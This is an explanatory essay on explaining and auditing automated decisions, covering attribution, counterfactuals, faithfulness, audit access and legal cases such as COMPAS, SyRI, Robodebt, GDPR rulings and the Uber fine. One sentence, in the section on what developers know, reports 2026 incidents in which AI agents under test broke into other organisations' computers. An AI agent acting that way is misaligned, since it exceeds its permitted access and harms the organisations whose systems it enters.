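# Explaining and auditing AI decisions: the methods, what they can show, and why the law demands them

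## What does it mean to explain or to audit an AI decision?

Explaining an AI decision means describing how an AI system arrived at an output, such as a refused loan or a rejected job application. Auditing an AI system means checking it, or the organisation behind it, against a stated claim or standard. Lenders, insurers, employers and public agencies use such systems to sort people, and those people, along with courts and regulators, want to know on what grounds. Both words cover several kinds of evidence that are easy to confuse. For instance, an accurate account of how software reached a refusal does not show whether the refusal was right.

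### From features to a decision

A model, in this field, is a program whose behaviour depends on numbers learned from data and not on rules that a person wrote. Its inputs are features, single pieces of information such as income or number of late payments. Suppose an employer screens applications with a model that has only three features: years of relevant experience, number of required skills on the CV, and months out of work. During training, a procedure runs through the records of past applicants and adjusts one number per feature, its weight, until the scores match the recorded outcomes as closely as possible. The result might be:

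$\text{score} = 1.0 + 0.3 \times \text{years} + 0.5 \times \text{skills} - 0.1 \times \text{months out of work}$

An applicant with four years of experience, three skills and a 14-month gap gets 1.0 + 1.2 + 1.5 − 1.4 = 2.3. The employer invites everyone who scores 3.0 or more, so she receives a refusal. The rule that each month out of work subtracts a tenth of a point came from the data; nobody wrote it. But the deployer (the organisation that uses the system, as distinct from the developer who built it) chose the cut-off, so studying the model will not explain why it is 3.0 and not 2.0.

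Anyone can read that formula. A neural network also uses weights and sums, but arranges them in layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by its weights, adds them up, applies a simple non-linear step, such as setting negative results to zero, and passes the results on. These intermediate results are called activations. Because of the non-linear steps, the effect of one feature depends on the values of the others, so a month out of work no longer has a fixed effect.

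A large language model is a neural network that works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the notation of *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026), the network turns the text so far into a list of numbers $h$ and gives each token $y$ in its vocabulary the score $\ell_y = h^\top W_y$, where $W_y$ is a row of learned weights for that token. A standard function converts the scores into probabilities, and the program picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. If the employer gives the CV to such a model, a refusal means that the word "reject" received a high score. Someone with the model's files can look up every number that went into that score, but there are billions of them, none is labelled, and no single one corresponds to "gap too long".

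### Three sources of opacity

Different things may keep the applicant from seeing how the decision to refuse her was made. In *How the machine thinks*, Burrell (2016) distinguishes three sources of opacity in systems such as spam filters, fraud detection and credit scoring: deliberate secrecy by companies or states, technical illiteracy, and the machine-learning algorithms themselves, together with the scale at which they work.

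Two job seekers, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, sued Eightfold AI, whose software large employers such as Microsoft and PayPal use to vet candidates, Fortune (2026) reported. Their *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act* alleges that Eightfold collects sensitive and often inaccurate information about applicants and scores them from 0 to 5 with technology hidden from them. The plaintiffs say the company broke the law by not letting applicants see and correct that information. The law firm Akin Gump, in *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026), adds that the software allegedly labeled applicants with terms such as "team player" or "introvert" before any human looked at their applications. These claims are still allegations, but if they are true, a good part of the remedy would simply be to show applicants their files.

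A competent adviser or a plain summary can make up for a lack of expertise. Without one, many applicants might not understand the three-feature formula even if the employer published it. Neither disclosure nor advice does much about complexity. An expert with all the weights of a large language model still cannot say why it wrote "reject". Explanation methods mostly try to address complexity, so they are a doubtful remedy for secrecy.

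### Transparency, explanation and audit

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) distinguishes three related terms in *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a part of its risk management framework that it is now revising. Transparency concerns what happened in the system, explainability concerns how the system made a decision, and interpretability concerns why it made that decision and what the output means to the user. Usage varies, and Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) use "explainability" and "interpretability" interchangeably in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. Here, "explanation" covers both.

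For the refused applicant, transparency would mean learning that software scored her, who built it, what data it used and what the cut-off was. An explanation would add that her time out of work took 1.4 points off her score. An audit might examine the system without ever mentioning her. For example, an auditor could take last year's ten thousand applications and check whether men and women passed at similar rates, or whether the scores predicted later performance. The system could pass both checks and still have treated her wrongly.

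The definitions of audit in the literature agree on the essentials. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) describes structured evaluations of how well models and methods meet specific requirements. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) puts more emphasis on the organisation. In its definition, a qualified party examines the organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to assure others that its statements are accurate or that it meets the applicable standards. The paper also divides the work into verification, which confirms a particular claim, such as the vendor's statement that its model does not use age, and evaluation, which measures a property, such as how often the model rejects people who would have done well. The auditor is someone other than the builder, except in an internal audit.

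NIST notes that a transparent system is not necessarily accurate or fair, but that it is hard to find out whether an opaque one is.

### Kinds of explanation, and what makes one faithful

A global explanation covers a model's behaviour on all inputs, while a local explanation covers one decision or a small set of them. The formula above is a global explanation of the hiring model, and putting one applicant's figures into it gives a local one.

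When people can read a model directly, the model is its own explanation. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021) calls such models self-interpretable and gives decision trees and regression formulas as the most common examples. A model that nobody can read needs a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after training, often just by sending the model inputs and recording its outputs.

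Some researchers hold that making a model readable reduces its accuracy. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, whose position Phillips and colleagues summarise, argues that it doesn't have to. She recommends that people avoid opaque models in high-stakes decisions unless they can prove that no readable model is as accurate. For language models, there is now some evidence, but not much. Madsen and colleagues, at the company Guide Labs, built an eight-billion-parameter model that passes its predictions through a layer of concepts, drawn from a library of over 33,000 with human-readable names. They report that it comes within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of open models of similar size trained on 2 to 16 times as much computation. These results come from the model's own developer, and the model is of modest size.

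Jacovi and Goldberg caution that "inherently interpretable" is a claim that needs testing. Researchers once treated attention weights (numbers that control how strongly a language model draws on each word of its input) as a built-in explanation, but later work cast doubt on this.

The test for an explanation here is faithfulness, the degree to which it matches what the model computed. Jacovi and Goldberg insist on distinguishing this from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. They give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. If the explanation is persuasive but unfaithful, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation.

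An explanation can help people make better decisions without reflecting how the model reached its answer, so its usefulness can't be a test of its faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg show this with an invented case. A tool is supposed to highlight the words in a text that drove a model's answer, but it marks random content words when the answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though the highlights contain no information about which words the model relied on.

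Perfect faithfulness is probably out of reach, since an explanation simpler than the computation must leave something out. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore propose judging faithfulness by degree, asking whether an explanation is faithful enough for a particular task or a set of similar inputs. That degree is still hard to measure. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that researchers cannot observe a model's reasoning directly, so they rely on proxies that make different assumptions and whose results can vary across tasks and models.

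### NIST's four principles

NIST made an early official attempt to say what a good explanation is. It published a draft in August 2020, took comments, held a workshop in January 2021 and, as NIST records, issued the final version that September. The final text applies to systems that someone intends or requires to be explainable, and it concedes that not every AI system needs to be. Its four principles are:

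- Explanation: the system delivers or contains evidence or reasons for its outputs, its processes or both.
- Meaningful: the people for whom the explanation is intended can understand it.
- Explanation accuracy: the explanation correctly reflects the reason for the output, or the system's process.
- Knowledge limits: the system operates only under the conditions for which its makers designed it, and only when it is confident enough in its output.

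NIST's draft, as the law firm Hunton reproduced it at the time, said that systems should supply evidence or reasons for "all outputs". This was stricter than the final version, which dropped that phrase. The draft was looser on knowledge limits, because it joined the two conditions with "or" where the final version has "and".

The first principle sets no standard of quality, so a system that attaches a false and unintelligible reason to each output satisfies it. The next two principles require the reasons to be intelligible and accurate. These requirements can conflict. Phillips and colleagues give the example of a weather alert that reads "Tornado Warning: Take Action!", which everyone understands but which omits why the forecasters issued it. The fourth principle covers cases in which the system should give no answer, as when someone gives a bird classifier a picture of an apple.

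Explanation accuracy is close to what other researchers call faithfulness. Phillips and colleagues distinguish it from decision accuracy, which is whether the system's judgement was correct. An explanation can be faithful even if the decision was wrong, and vice versa.

### Five claims that need separate evidence

Back to the applicant with 2.3 points. There are at least five things that an explanation or an audit might establish about her case.

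One kind of explanation identifies which inputs mattered. An attribution is a number that expresses how much a feature contributed to one output, compared with a reference input, or baseline. Different baselines can give different attributions that are all correct. Compared with an applicant who has zero for every feature, her skills contribute most, at +1.5. Compared with a typical applicant, who has six years of experience, three skills, no gap and a score of 4.3, her skills contribute nothing, her experience contributes −0.6 and her gap contributes −1.4.

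Another question is what change would have altered the outcome. A counterfactual explanation names such a change: she would have reached 3.0 with a gap of seven months, or 3.3 with two more skills. She cannot shorten a past gap, but she can perhaps acquire the skills. That gives her recourse, meaning steps towards a different decision next time. Recourse takes the present refusal as correct, so a list of skills to acquire gives her no grounds for overturning it. The ability to obtain such grounds is called contestability.

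A further question is what computation produced the score. For the three-feature model, the formula is the complete answer. For a neural network, someone has to work out the computation from the weights and activations, and partial findings easily mislead. Madsen and colleagues point out, for example, that a probe, which tests whether some information can be read off the activations, shows that the information is present but not that the model uses it.

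An explanation can be accurate even when the decision is wrong. Suppose the software that reads CVs missed a job on the second page of the applicant's CV, and she was never out of work. Her correct score is 3.7, and she should have been invited. The attributions, the counterfactual and the formula still accurately describe why she was refused. Finding the mistake requires checking her actual work history. Even with the right inputs, whether the decision is correct depends on whether she could do the job, and employers rarely find that out about the people they reject.

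Finally, someone may ask whether the system as a whole is fair and safe. If 50% of men and 30% of women pass the cut-off, the women's impact ratio (their selection rate divided by that of the most often selected group) is 0.6. An auditor can compute this ratio without explaining any individual decision. But a good ratio is not enough to show that the system is fair, because, as Casper and colleagues observe, a system can pass simple statistical tests of non-discrimination and still have undesirable biases in its underlying reasoning. For the most capable general-purpose models, the question also covers misuse, theft of the model and the developer's conduct. Brundage and colleagues argue that tests of a model in isolation cannot answer this broader question, because risk also depends on the surrounding software, the hardware and how the company governs itself.

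### What an investigator may see

Which of these claims people can check depends on their access to the system. With what Casper and colleagues call black-box access, an auditor can choose inputs and observe outputs. With white-box access, an auditor can also inspect the model's weights and activations and train the model further as a test. Grey-box access falls between the two and might include the probabilities of a language model's possible next words. Outside-the-box access covers documentation, source code, training data and the results of internal tests, to which Brundage and colleagues add governance records and interviews with staff. Papers draw these boundaries differently, and *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) counts source code as part of white-box access. It argues that an audit needs at least black-box access, which yields concrete evidence about the specific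 system under examination. How much more access auditors should get is disputed.

With black-box access, an investigator of the applicant's refusal could resubmit the application with the gap shortened month by month and would see the outcome change at seven months, but could not be sure whether the model or a filter in front of it was responsible. White-box access would show the investigator the weight of −0.1. Neither kind of access would reveal that the software had lost a page of the CV. To discover that, the investigator would need to compare the original document with the record that went into the model. To learn why the cut-off is 3.0, the investigator would probably have to ask the person who chose it.

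## Why do lawmakers ask for explanations and audits?

Most reasons for requiring explanations and audits are older than machine learning. They come from cases where a lender, a court or a government agency made an important decision about people who could not find out why.

### Reasons for a credit refusal

In the early 1970s many American lenders refused married women credit in their own names, or ignored part of their income. Congress banned discrimination by sex and marital status in the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, but a woman who received a refusal without reasons could not tell whether the lender had obeyed the law. In 1976 Congress added race, religion, age and other grounds, and gave refused applicants a right to a statement of reasons. The Senate committee that reported on the bill expected that lenders who had to state reasons would be less likely to discriminate, that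 applicants would learn how to improve their standing, and that those refused because of wrong information could correct it.

If a lender refuses a loan because of "too many late payments", the applicant knows what to change and can object if she never paid late. But someone would have to compare many applications to find out whether the lender accepts men with the same record.

### Due process and the secret risk score

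Eric Loomis pleaded guilty to two charges in Wisconsin. According to Midpage's summary, *State v. Eric L. Loomis*, the report prepared for his sentencing gave him high risk scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates the risk of reoffending from data about groups of offenders. The judge referred to the scores, among other factors, and denied him probation. Loomis asked for a new sentence.

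The appeals court passed the case to the state's highest court, asking whether due process forbids judges to rely on such scores. The two possible grounds were that trade secrecy stops defendants from challenging the program's scientific validity and that the program takes gender into account (Wisconsin State Public Defender, *Court of Appeals certifies issues challenging use of COMPAS assessments at sentencing*, 2015).

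In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court unanimously allowed the scores. The justices reasoned that Loomis could check the answers and the criminal record that went into his assessment, although he could not see how the program weighed them. They also set conditions, including a written notice of the tool's limitations in any sentencing report with a COMPAS score, according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016). Urban Milwaukee's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor* reports that one limitation was that Wisconsin had not tested the software on its own population. The justices also acknowledged concerns about race, which had arisen partly from a disputed statistical analysis by the news organisation ProPublica.

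The notice warns a judge about the tool in general, but gives the defendant nothing he can use to challenge his own score. Even a full explanation of that score would not have answered the larger question of whether COMPAS predicted reoffending in Wisconsin, which only a validation study could show. In her concurrence in *State v. Eric L. Loomis*, Abrahamson wrote instead that a court that considers such a score must set out a meaningful process of reasoning on the record, which a judge can do without knowing how the software works.

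### Welfare and fraud detection

Four years later a Dutch court was much less tolerant of secrecy. SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie) was a legal instrument that let Dutch agencies link their data about residents to flag possible benefit, allowance and tax fraud. Liberties' *Dutch Court Rules Welfare Surveillance System Violates ECHR* notes that the agencies used it in so-called problem neighbourhoods. According to OpenGlobalRights' *Landmark judgment from Netherlands on digital welfare states*, pilot projects ran for nearly a decade without a specific legal basis. Parliament then passed the SyRI law in 2014 without meaningful debate, and several legislators later struggled to remember being involved.

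The government did not disclose the risk model or its indicators, even to the judges. In *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), the Hague District Court held that the law violated the right to respect for private life, partly because it was "insufficiently transparent and verifiable". The judges objected that SyRI risked discriminating against poor and immigrant residents, and that nobody outside the government could check whether it did. They did not need to find a person whom it had falsely accused. The Wisconsin justices dealt with an uncheckable score by adding a warning, while the Dutch judges counted the lack of any check against the whole scheme. The two rulings don't contradict each other, because they rest on different law.

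In the Dutch childcare benefits affair, the tax administration wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters over more than a decade and demanded that they repay their benefits, often tens of thousands of euros. Many lost their savings or their homes, and the government resigned over the affair in January 2021. From 2013 the administration used a risk model to choose applications for manual review. The Dutch data protection authority found in 2020 that one of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, and that this was discriminatory.

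A list of the model's features or an audit comparing how often it selected Dutch and non-Dutch applicants would have exposed the problem years earlier. But neither would have ended the affair, because much of the damage came from a rule unrelated to the model, which officials applied afterwards. Under this rule, they reclaimed the entire benefit when parents had made a small mistake or could not prove part of their costs.

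The Dutch tax administration (Belastingdienst) still has trouble showing that its selection tools are lawful. A note from the administration lists the concerns of the data protection authority: it is unclear whether the administration can show that its selection criteria are objective and lawful, there is no regular check for discrimination, and meaningful human review after a selection is sometimes missing or unproven. In a letter of August 2025, the authority asked for a plan that includes such checks (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2025).

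Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, used simple arithmetic rather than a learned model to check whether people had claimed too much in benefits. Benefits there depend on a person's income in each fortnight, but the tax office holds annual figures. As Vredenburgh (2022) explains in *The Right to Explanation*, the program divided annual income by the number of fortnights in a year (26, though she gives 24) and treated the result as the person's income in each one. Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, A$26,000 in total, then lost the job and lived on benefits. The program would assign her an income of A$1,000 for every fortnight, including the thirteen in which she earned nothing, and calculate that she had claimed too much.

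The scheme most affected people with seasonal or insecure work, and it produced hundreds of thousands of debt notices before the government abandoned the method in 2019. A royal commission concluded in 2023 that the scheme had been neither fair nor legal. An auditor who compared a few dozen debts with the recipients' payslips could have found the error. Individuals could find it too once they knew the method. Vredenburgh points out that public campaigns spread the general formula and people then corrected their debts without any explanation of their own notices.

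The Dutch government concluded from its own failures, and told the Eerste Kamer (the Dutch senate), that citizens must be able to know how a decision was made, even when algorithms play a part, and what legal remedies they have. The data protection authority made a separate case for audits in a text that the Eerste Kamer (2025) published. It wants agencies to be open about their algorithms with parliament and outside investigators, so that audit offices, ombudsmen and journalists can examine the algorithms independently and report back. Such reports would presumably help legislators who cannot recall passing the SyRI law more than explanations of individual decisions would.

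### What AI developers know and governments do not

Large language models and other general-purpose systems have added a newer reason, which concerns an agency's dealings with a company more than a citizen's dealings with an agency. The developer of a highly capable model chooses which dangers to test for, runs most of the tests before release, and may hold a version without safeguards that outsiders never see. Officials who want to know whether the model could help someone break into computer networks must either trust the developer or find someone who can check. This worry was theoretical until incidents in 2026 in which AI agents under test broke into other organisations' computers.

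Developers cannot safely publish everything outsiders would need to check their claims, because model weights and descriptions of security weaknesses are dangerous in the wrong hands. This is the main argument for having auditors examine such material in confidence and report whether the claims are true. Explaining one output to one user would do almost nothing to help verify those claims.

### The argument from self-advocacy

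These cases show that explanations can be useful, but not that people have a right to them. Vredenburgh makes the most influential argument for such a right. Following the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, she treats a right as a constraint on decision-makers that must protect an important and widespread interest that is under threat, do so better than the alternatives, and not be so burdensome that anyone could reasonably reject it.

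Vredenburgh calls this interest "informed self-advocacy", which is people's ability to influence the rules they live under, plan their conduct by those rules, and hold decision-makers to account for mistakes and unfairness. She thinks it matters most in hierarchies that people cannot realistically avoid. A court or a welfare office can do someone great harm, and the harm is legitimate only if that person had a chance to follow the rules and to correct errors. The argument isn't specific to software. Her opening example is Josef K. in Kafka's *The Trial*, whom officials arrest and execute without ever telling him the charge.

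Her right requires an explanation of the relevant rule and the main reasons for it, which people need to influence rules or challenge decisions. It also requires an explanation of what generally causes the outcome that the rule rewards, such as what makes borrowers likely to repay, so that people can plan. It does not require an account of how a computer produced a particular result.

Most people may need an explanation to challenge a decision, even though evidence of wrongdoing is sometimes enough. Vredenburgh discusses Kyle Behm, who applied for several low-skilled service jobs in 2012 and 2013 and got none of them. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result, on a personality test. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, suspected discrimination. The test result was enough for his father to file a complaint, even without an explanation. But most applicants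 have no lawyer in the family, and they would not know why an employer considers a test score relevant or whether it has good grounds to.

The hardest problem for Vredenburgh's view is cost. An explanation simple enough for everyone may leave out what matters, a detailed one is useless to people who can't afford an expert, and tailoring explanations to each person would be very expensive for the decision-maker. She proposes requiring only a high-level description of the rules and giving people free experts to help them use it. She cites Indiana, which automated part of its welfare system. Applicants received notices of "failure to cooperate" and no longer had a caseworker who could tell them which form or signature was missing.

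Recent critics doubt that this is enough. Taylor, in *Explanation and The Right to Explanation* (2023), argues that the explanations people want are difficult or impossible to extract from automated systems, and proposes judging the systems by their outcomes. Karlan and Kugelberg, in *No right to an explanation* (2025), deny that the right exists in most cases and for most kinds of explanation. Cordasco and Véliz (*Journal of Business Ethics*, 2026) accept that people have an interest in self-advocacy but deny that this interest alone can support a general right. An explanation serves that interest only if it is true and can be independently checked. But in some decisions, perhaps including the choice of a research director, the decision-maker discovers the criteria along the way, so nobody can list them in advance. Requiring checkable reasons in such cases pushes decision-makers towards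 criteria that are easy to state, which makes the decisions worse. Cordasco and Véliz would still require full explanations in some cases, on grounds of legality, fairness and trust.

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, reply to several of the critics that the alternatives those critics propose have drawbacks too. If independent institutions certify systems, or evaluators measure their effects on society, the individual no longer has any part in the process. That seems right, but it supports keeping a role for individuals alongside audits more than it supports any specific form of explanation. Cordasco and Véliz's objection also has little bearing on the welfare cases, because whether a parent is entitled to childcare benefit depends on rules that the legislature wrote beforehand.

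### Objections

Human decision-makers are often opaque too. A recruiter may not know why she preferred one candidate, and the reason she gives may not be the real one. Asking more of software looks like a double standard, a worry that Huang and Grote trace to Zerilli and colleagues (2019). Vredenburgh can answer that she holds institutions to the same standard whether they use people or software, and that the law already requires reasons from many human decision-makers. British employers, for example, must give reasons for a dismissal if the employee asks for them. The objection is stronger for ordinary job rejections, which a human recruiter usually doesn't have to explain. But even there, a single model can repeat the same mistake for every applicant at every company that uses it, whereas a hundred recruiters will make different mistakes.

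Some philosophers hold that accuracy matters more than explainability in medicine. *Accuracy is not all you need!* (Buijsman, 2026) presents Alex London's argument for this view. London observed in 2019 that doctors have often used effective treatments without understanding why they work. Choosing an explainable but less accurate system harms patients if it misses more diseases.

Buijsman objects that people who use an accurate system may still make inaccurate decisions. He cites an experiment in which participants judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. Those who worked alone were right 55.5% of the time, while those who saw the output of an 86% accurate system were right 53.9% of the time, mainly because they kept their own answer in 72% of disagreements. People can also rely on a system too much. In a study of 181 professional recruiters who assessed 44 candidates, those with an 85%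 accurate system did worse than those with a 75% accurate one because they put in less effort.

So an accurate system can still lead to bad decisions, but an explanation would not necessarily fix them. Buijsman concedes that current explanations typically fall short of what he wants from them. He therefore recommends giving opaque systems a supporting role, in which a person can still explain the final decision without referring to the system's output. Abrahamson asked much the same of judges. London's argument depends on a trade-off between accuracy and explainability, and Buijsman notes that empirical studies have not found a clear one. Where the trade-off exists and the software acts without a human in between, London's argument seems hard to answer.

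Disclosing a rule can also encourage people to game it. If the employer in the earlier example announced that each listed skill adds half a point, some applicants would simply list more skills. Vredenburgh suggests telling people what produces the desired result, here competence at the work, rather than which stand-ins the model counts. This reduces gaming but gives the applicant less useful information, because the stand-ins decided her case. Huang and Grote add that advantaged people are better at exploiting such information, so disclosure could widen inequality. The risk of gaming depends heavily on the rule. Knowing that Robodebt averaged incomes, for example, would only have helped people show that a debt was wrong.

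Finally, audits and explanations cost money, and they can expose trade secrets. Vredenburgh infers that the burden is tolerable because duties to give reasons already exist, and she points to ways of limiting it. In US discrimination law, for instance, an employer has to justify a hiring practice once a troubling statistical pattern appears, not after every rejection. The free experts she proposes would cost much more, and Huang and Grote leave open how much expense the right can justify. Failing to check can also be expensive. In 2020 the Australian government announced that it would refund A$721 million in Robodebt payments.

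### Public demand in 2026

Many people who could ask for an explanation or a human review don't know they can. In April 2026 the Dutch data protection authority published a survey of 1,480 residents (PPC Land, 2026). Of the respondents, 37% did not know of their right to human intervention in important automated decisions. The same share believed in a right the researchers had made up, the right "not to be treated by a computer". About 19% had experienced an adverse decision, such as a job rejection, blocked account or refused loan, that the organisation could not explain. Of these, 44% complained to the organisation, 5% went to the authority and 39% did nothing.

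These figures need some care because the survey was done in April 2025, only 15% of the panel members who received the questionnaire completed it, and the results on complaints come from about 280 people. The answers about unexplained decisions also do not show whether software made them. The evidence of demand is mixed, since 43% wanted more information about protecting their data from algorithms and 44% did not.

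But people can hardly demand an explanation of an algorithm's decision if they don't notice that an algorithm was involved. Only 36% of participants thought an algorithm was a likely reason why a long-standing applicant for social housing was never invited to a viewing. The scenario was based on the real case of a man named Jason, who requested his own data and learned that software had miscalculated his income and excluded him at the first stage.

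This supports one of the proposals in BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026). BEUC, the federation of European consumer organisations, wants companies and agencies to explain significant decisions by high-risk systems without waiting for a request. Those that believe they owe no explanation would have to say why within a short deadline. BEUC also wants to link the right to an explanation to the right to complain, so that people could get an explanation and then report any sign of a violation to a regulator.

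BEUC hopes that explanations could reveal that a system used biased data or that nobody had validated it properly. The explanation of a single refusal will rarely show either, and a regulator would probably have to audit the system to find out. In their *Welkomstbrief aan de nieuwe voorzitter van de Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens* (2026), Bits of Freedom and Amnesty International accordingly asked the authority's new chair for more enforcement. Companies may not be ready to explain their systems or have them audited. According to Security Management's *Privacywaakhond gaat bedrijfsleven helpen bij gebruik algoritmes*, most of the 1,600 Dutch firms the authority surveyed were not entirely sure whether they used algorithms to process personal data.

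## What must people be told about automated decisions that affect them?

How much the refused job applicant can find out depends on where she lives, what she applied for, and whether a person had any real part in refusing her. The EU gives her a general right to an explanation if no person had a real part in the decision. In the US, the oldest and strongest duty covers only credit, but Colorado and California extend weaker duties to jobs, housing and other areas from January 2027.

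### The GDPR and the word "solely"

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) bars organisations from making decisions with legal or similarly significant effects on someone solely by automated means, unless a contract makes it necessary, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

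Article 15(1)(h) also requires organisations to give anyone subject to such a decision, on request, "meaningful information about the logic involved", along with the decision's significance and likely consequences. Articles 13 and 14 require organisations to provide the same information without being asked.

The GDPR's articles on automated decisions apply only to decisions that are "solely" automated. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, notes that Europe's data protection authorities said in 2017 that a token human review does not count as human involvement. If a recruiter clicks "confirm" on every score below 3.0, the decision is still solely automated. If she reads the CVs and sometimes invites people who scored 2.3, it probably isn't, in which case these articles don't require the employer to explain the score. The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but in February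 2026 it replaced Article 22 with rules that permit most automated decisions with significant effects, subject to safeguards.

Another way around the rule was for one company to score people and another to make the decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that banks use when they decide on loans. It argued that only the banks made decisions. In December 2023 the EU's highest court held that producing a score is an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise only the bank would have had to explain the score, and it could not see how SCHUFA had calculated it.

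### What counts as meaningful information

The EU Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) is the leading judgment on what the explanation must contain. An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. When she asked how the assessment was made, Dun & Bradstreet gave her a score that contradicted the decision by suggesting very good credit, and said it had weighted certain socio-demographic data about her equally.

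A Vienna court appointed an expert to work out what information CK needed. The expert listed the data used, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to CK for each factor, and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. To let CK check that this information was true, the company would also have to list the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

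The judges in Luxembourg chose a different standard, holding that CK has a right to a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. They reasoned that the right exists to help people contest decisions, which people cannot do effectively unless they understand the reasons for them. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard, because most people could not use either. The company must make clear which of her data it used, and the complexity of the calculation does not excuse it from explaining.

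The three-feature hiring formula might pass this test with a sentence or two of commentary. A large language model's weights would fail, even though they describe the computation more completely. But the words "actually applied" also rule out an explanation that is merely easy to follow, so the law requires faithfulness as well as plausibility, as the first section uses those terms.

The EU Court of Justice also said that the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell CK to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result. This is a counterfactual explanation, like telling the job applicant that a seven-month gap would have got her an invitation. Such an explanation would not reveal a mistake in her record, such as the lost page of her CV. To check for mistakes, she has a separate right, in the opening words of Article 15(1), to see her personal data.

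### Trade secrets

Dun & Bradstreet argued that disclosing anything further would reveal a trade secret. Austrian law supported this argument because it generally denied people access when that would compromise a business secret.

The EU Court of Justice rejected that rule. A company that believes the information contains trade secrets or other people's personal data must give it to the data protection authority or the court. That body weighs the interests in the particular case and decides how much the person may see. National legislators cannot settle the result in advance, and a company cannot use secrecy to justify withholding everything.

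This also partly answers the question of how anyone would know whether an explanation is true. A regulator or judge can compare what the company told CK with material such as the list of other people's scores, though the judges did not promise CK that list. The Wisconsin justices required no such check of the COMPAS formula.

The procedure is fairer than a flat refusal, but it is slow and needs expert help. CK won a final decision in October 2019 and was still trying to enforce it more than five years later. Some cases have since moved faster. Rijo reports that in May 2025 an Austrian court applied the judgment and gave a credit agency four weeks to supply proper information.

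### The Dutch draft on opaque models

In April 2026 the Dutch data protection authority published draft guidelines on the right to an explanation. According to Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* (2026), the authority wants everyone to get a general explanation beforehand, with the categories of data and the overall weight of each factor. On request, a person should also get a specific explanation, which covers the data that counted in her case, the weight of each factor, any intermediate scores, and how all this led to the outcome. To keep the text "concise", the authority recommends a short overview with a link to more detail.

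The authority is much stricter about the choice of model. PPC Land's *Dutch DPA opens consultation on explaining automated decisions to individuals* (2026) describes a spectrum from small decision trees and regressions, which are easy to explain, to opaque models. For some models in between, attributions and counterfactuals can help, but the authority cites research that found no available technique complete enough for an individual to check the decision. For opaque models, it sees no adequate technique. Before deploying such a model, an organisation must therefore establish whether it can meet its duty to explain.

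Asking a language model to explain itself doesn't count either. The draft's example is a model that answers "3" when someone asks for the square root of 9, then adds that 3 times 3 is 9. This justifies the answer but doesn't show how the system produced it.

Lawyers writing for Mondaq call this one of the strictest positions so far, and think it makes it practically impossible to use an opaque language model for automated decisions lawfully. The draft seems to go further than the judgment it builds on. The judges thought it could be enough to state how different data would have changed the result. An organisation can often produce such a statement even for an opaque model, by changing the inputs and running it again, though it is unclear whether the statement would be reliable enough.

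The draft follows the judgment more closely on secrecy. A company can limit an explanation to protect a trade secret or to stop people gaming the system, but it has to show a concrete risk, say that it has left something out, and tell the person where to complain.

The consultation closed on 26 May. CPDP's *The Right to an Explanation in Automated Decision Making*, the notice for a workshop the authority ran at a data protection conference that month, gave later in 2026 as the publication date for the final version. That version does not appear to have been published, so organisations should treat the consultation text as a strong hint of how the authority will enforce the law.

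### The Uber fine

The same authority fined Uber €824,990,000 in August 2026. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber's software automatically suspended drivers for suspected fraud or low customer reviews, and permanently deactivated some whose reviews stayed low. Drivers lost their income from Uber while their accounts were blocked. This happened from 2018 to 2022, and Uber has stopped the practice.

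The case began with a French complaint that more than 170 drivers made through a human rights association in 2020, according to *Automated decisions* (2026) by CNIL, the French data protection authority. Uber's fine is the second largest under the GDPR, as Sterling reported in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. Uber calls the fine disproportionate and says its policies include human reviews. It has appealed, and no court has given a final ruling.

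The authority found that Uber broke the law both by making fully automated decisions that Article 22 forbids and by telling drivers too little about them. Better notices would have fixed only the second violation.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act covers some decisions that fall outside the GDPR because a person took part in them. Article 86 (reproduced in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*) applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, which includes systems for hiring, creditworthiness and public benefits. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person affected must believe it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then obtain clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

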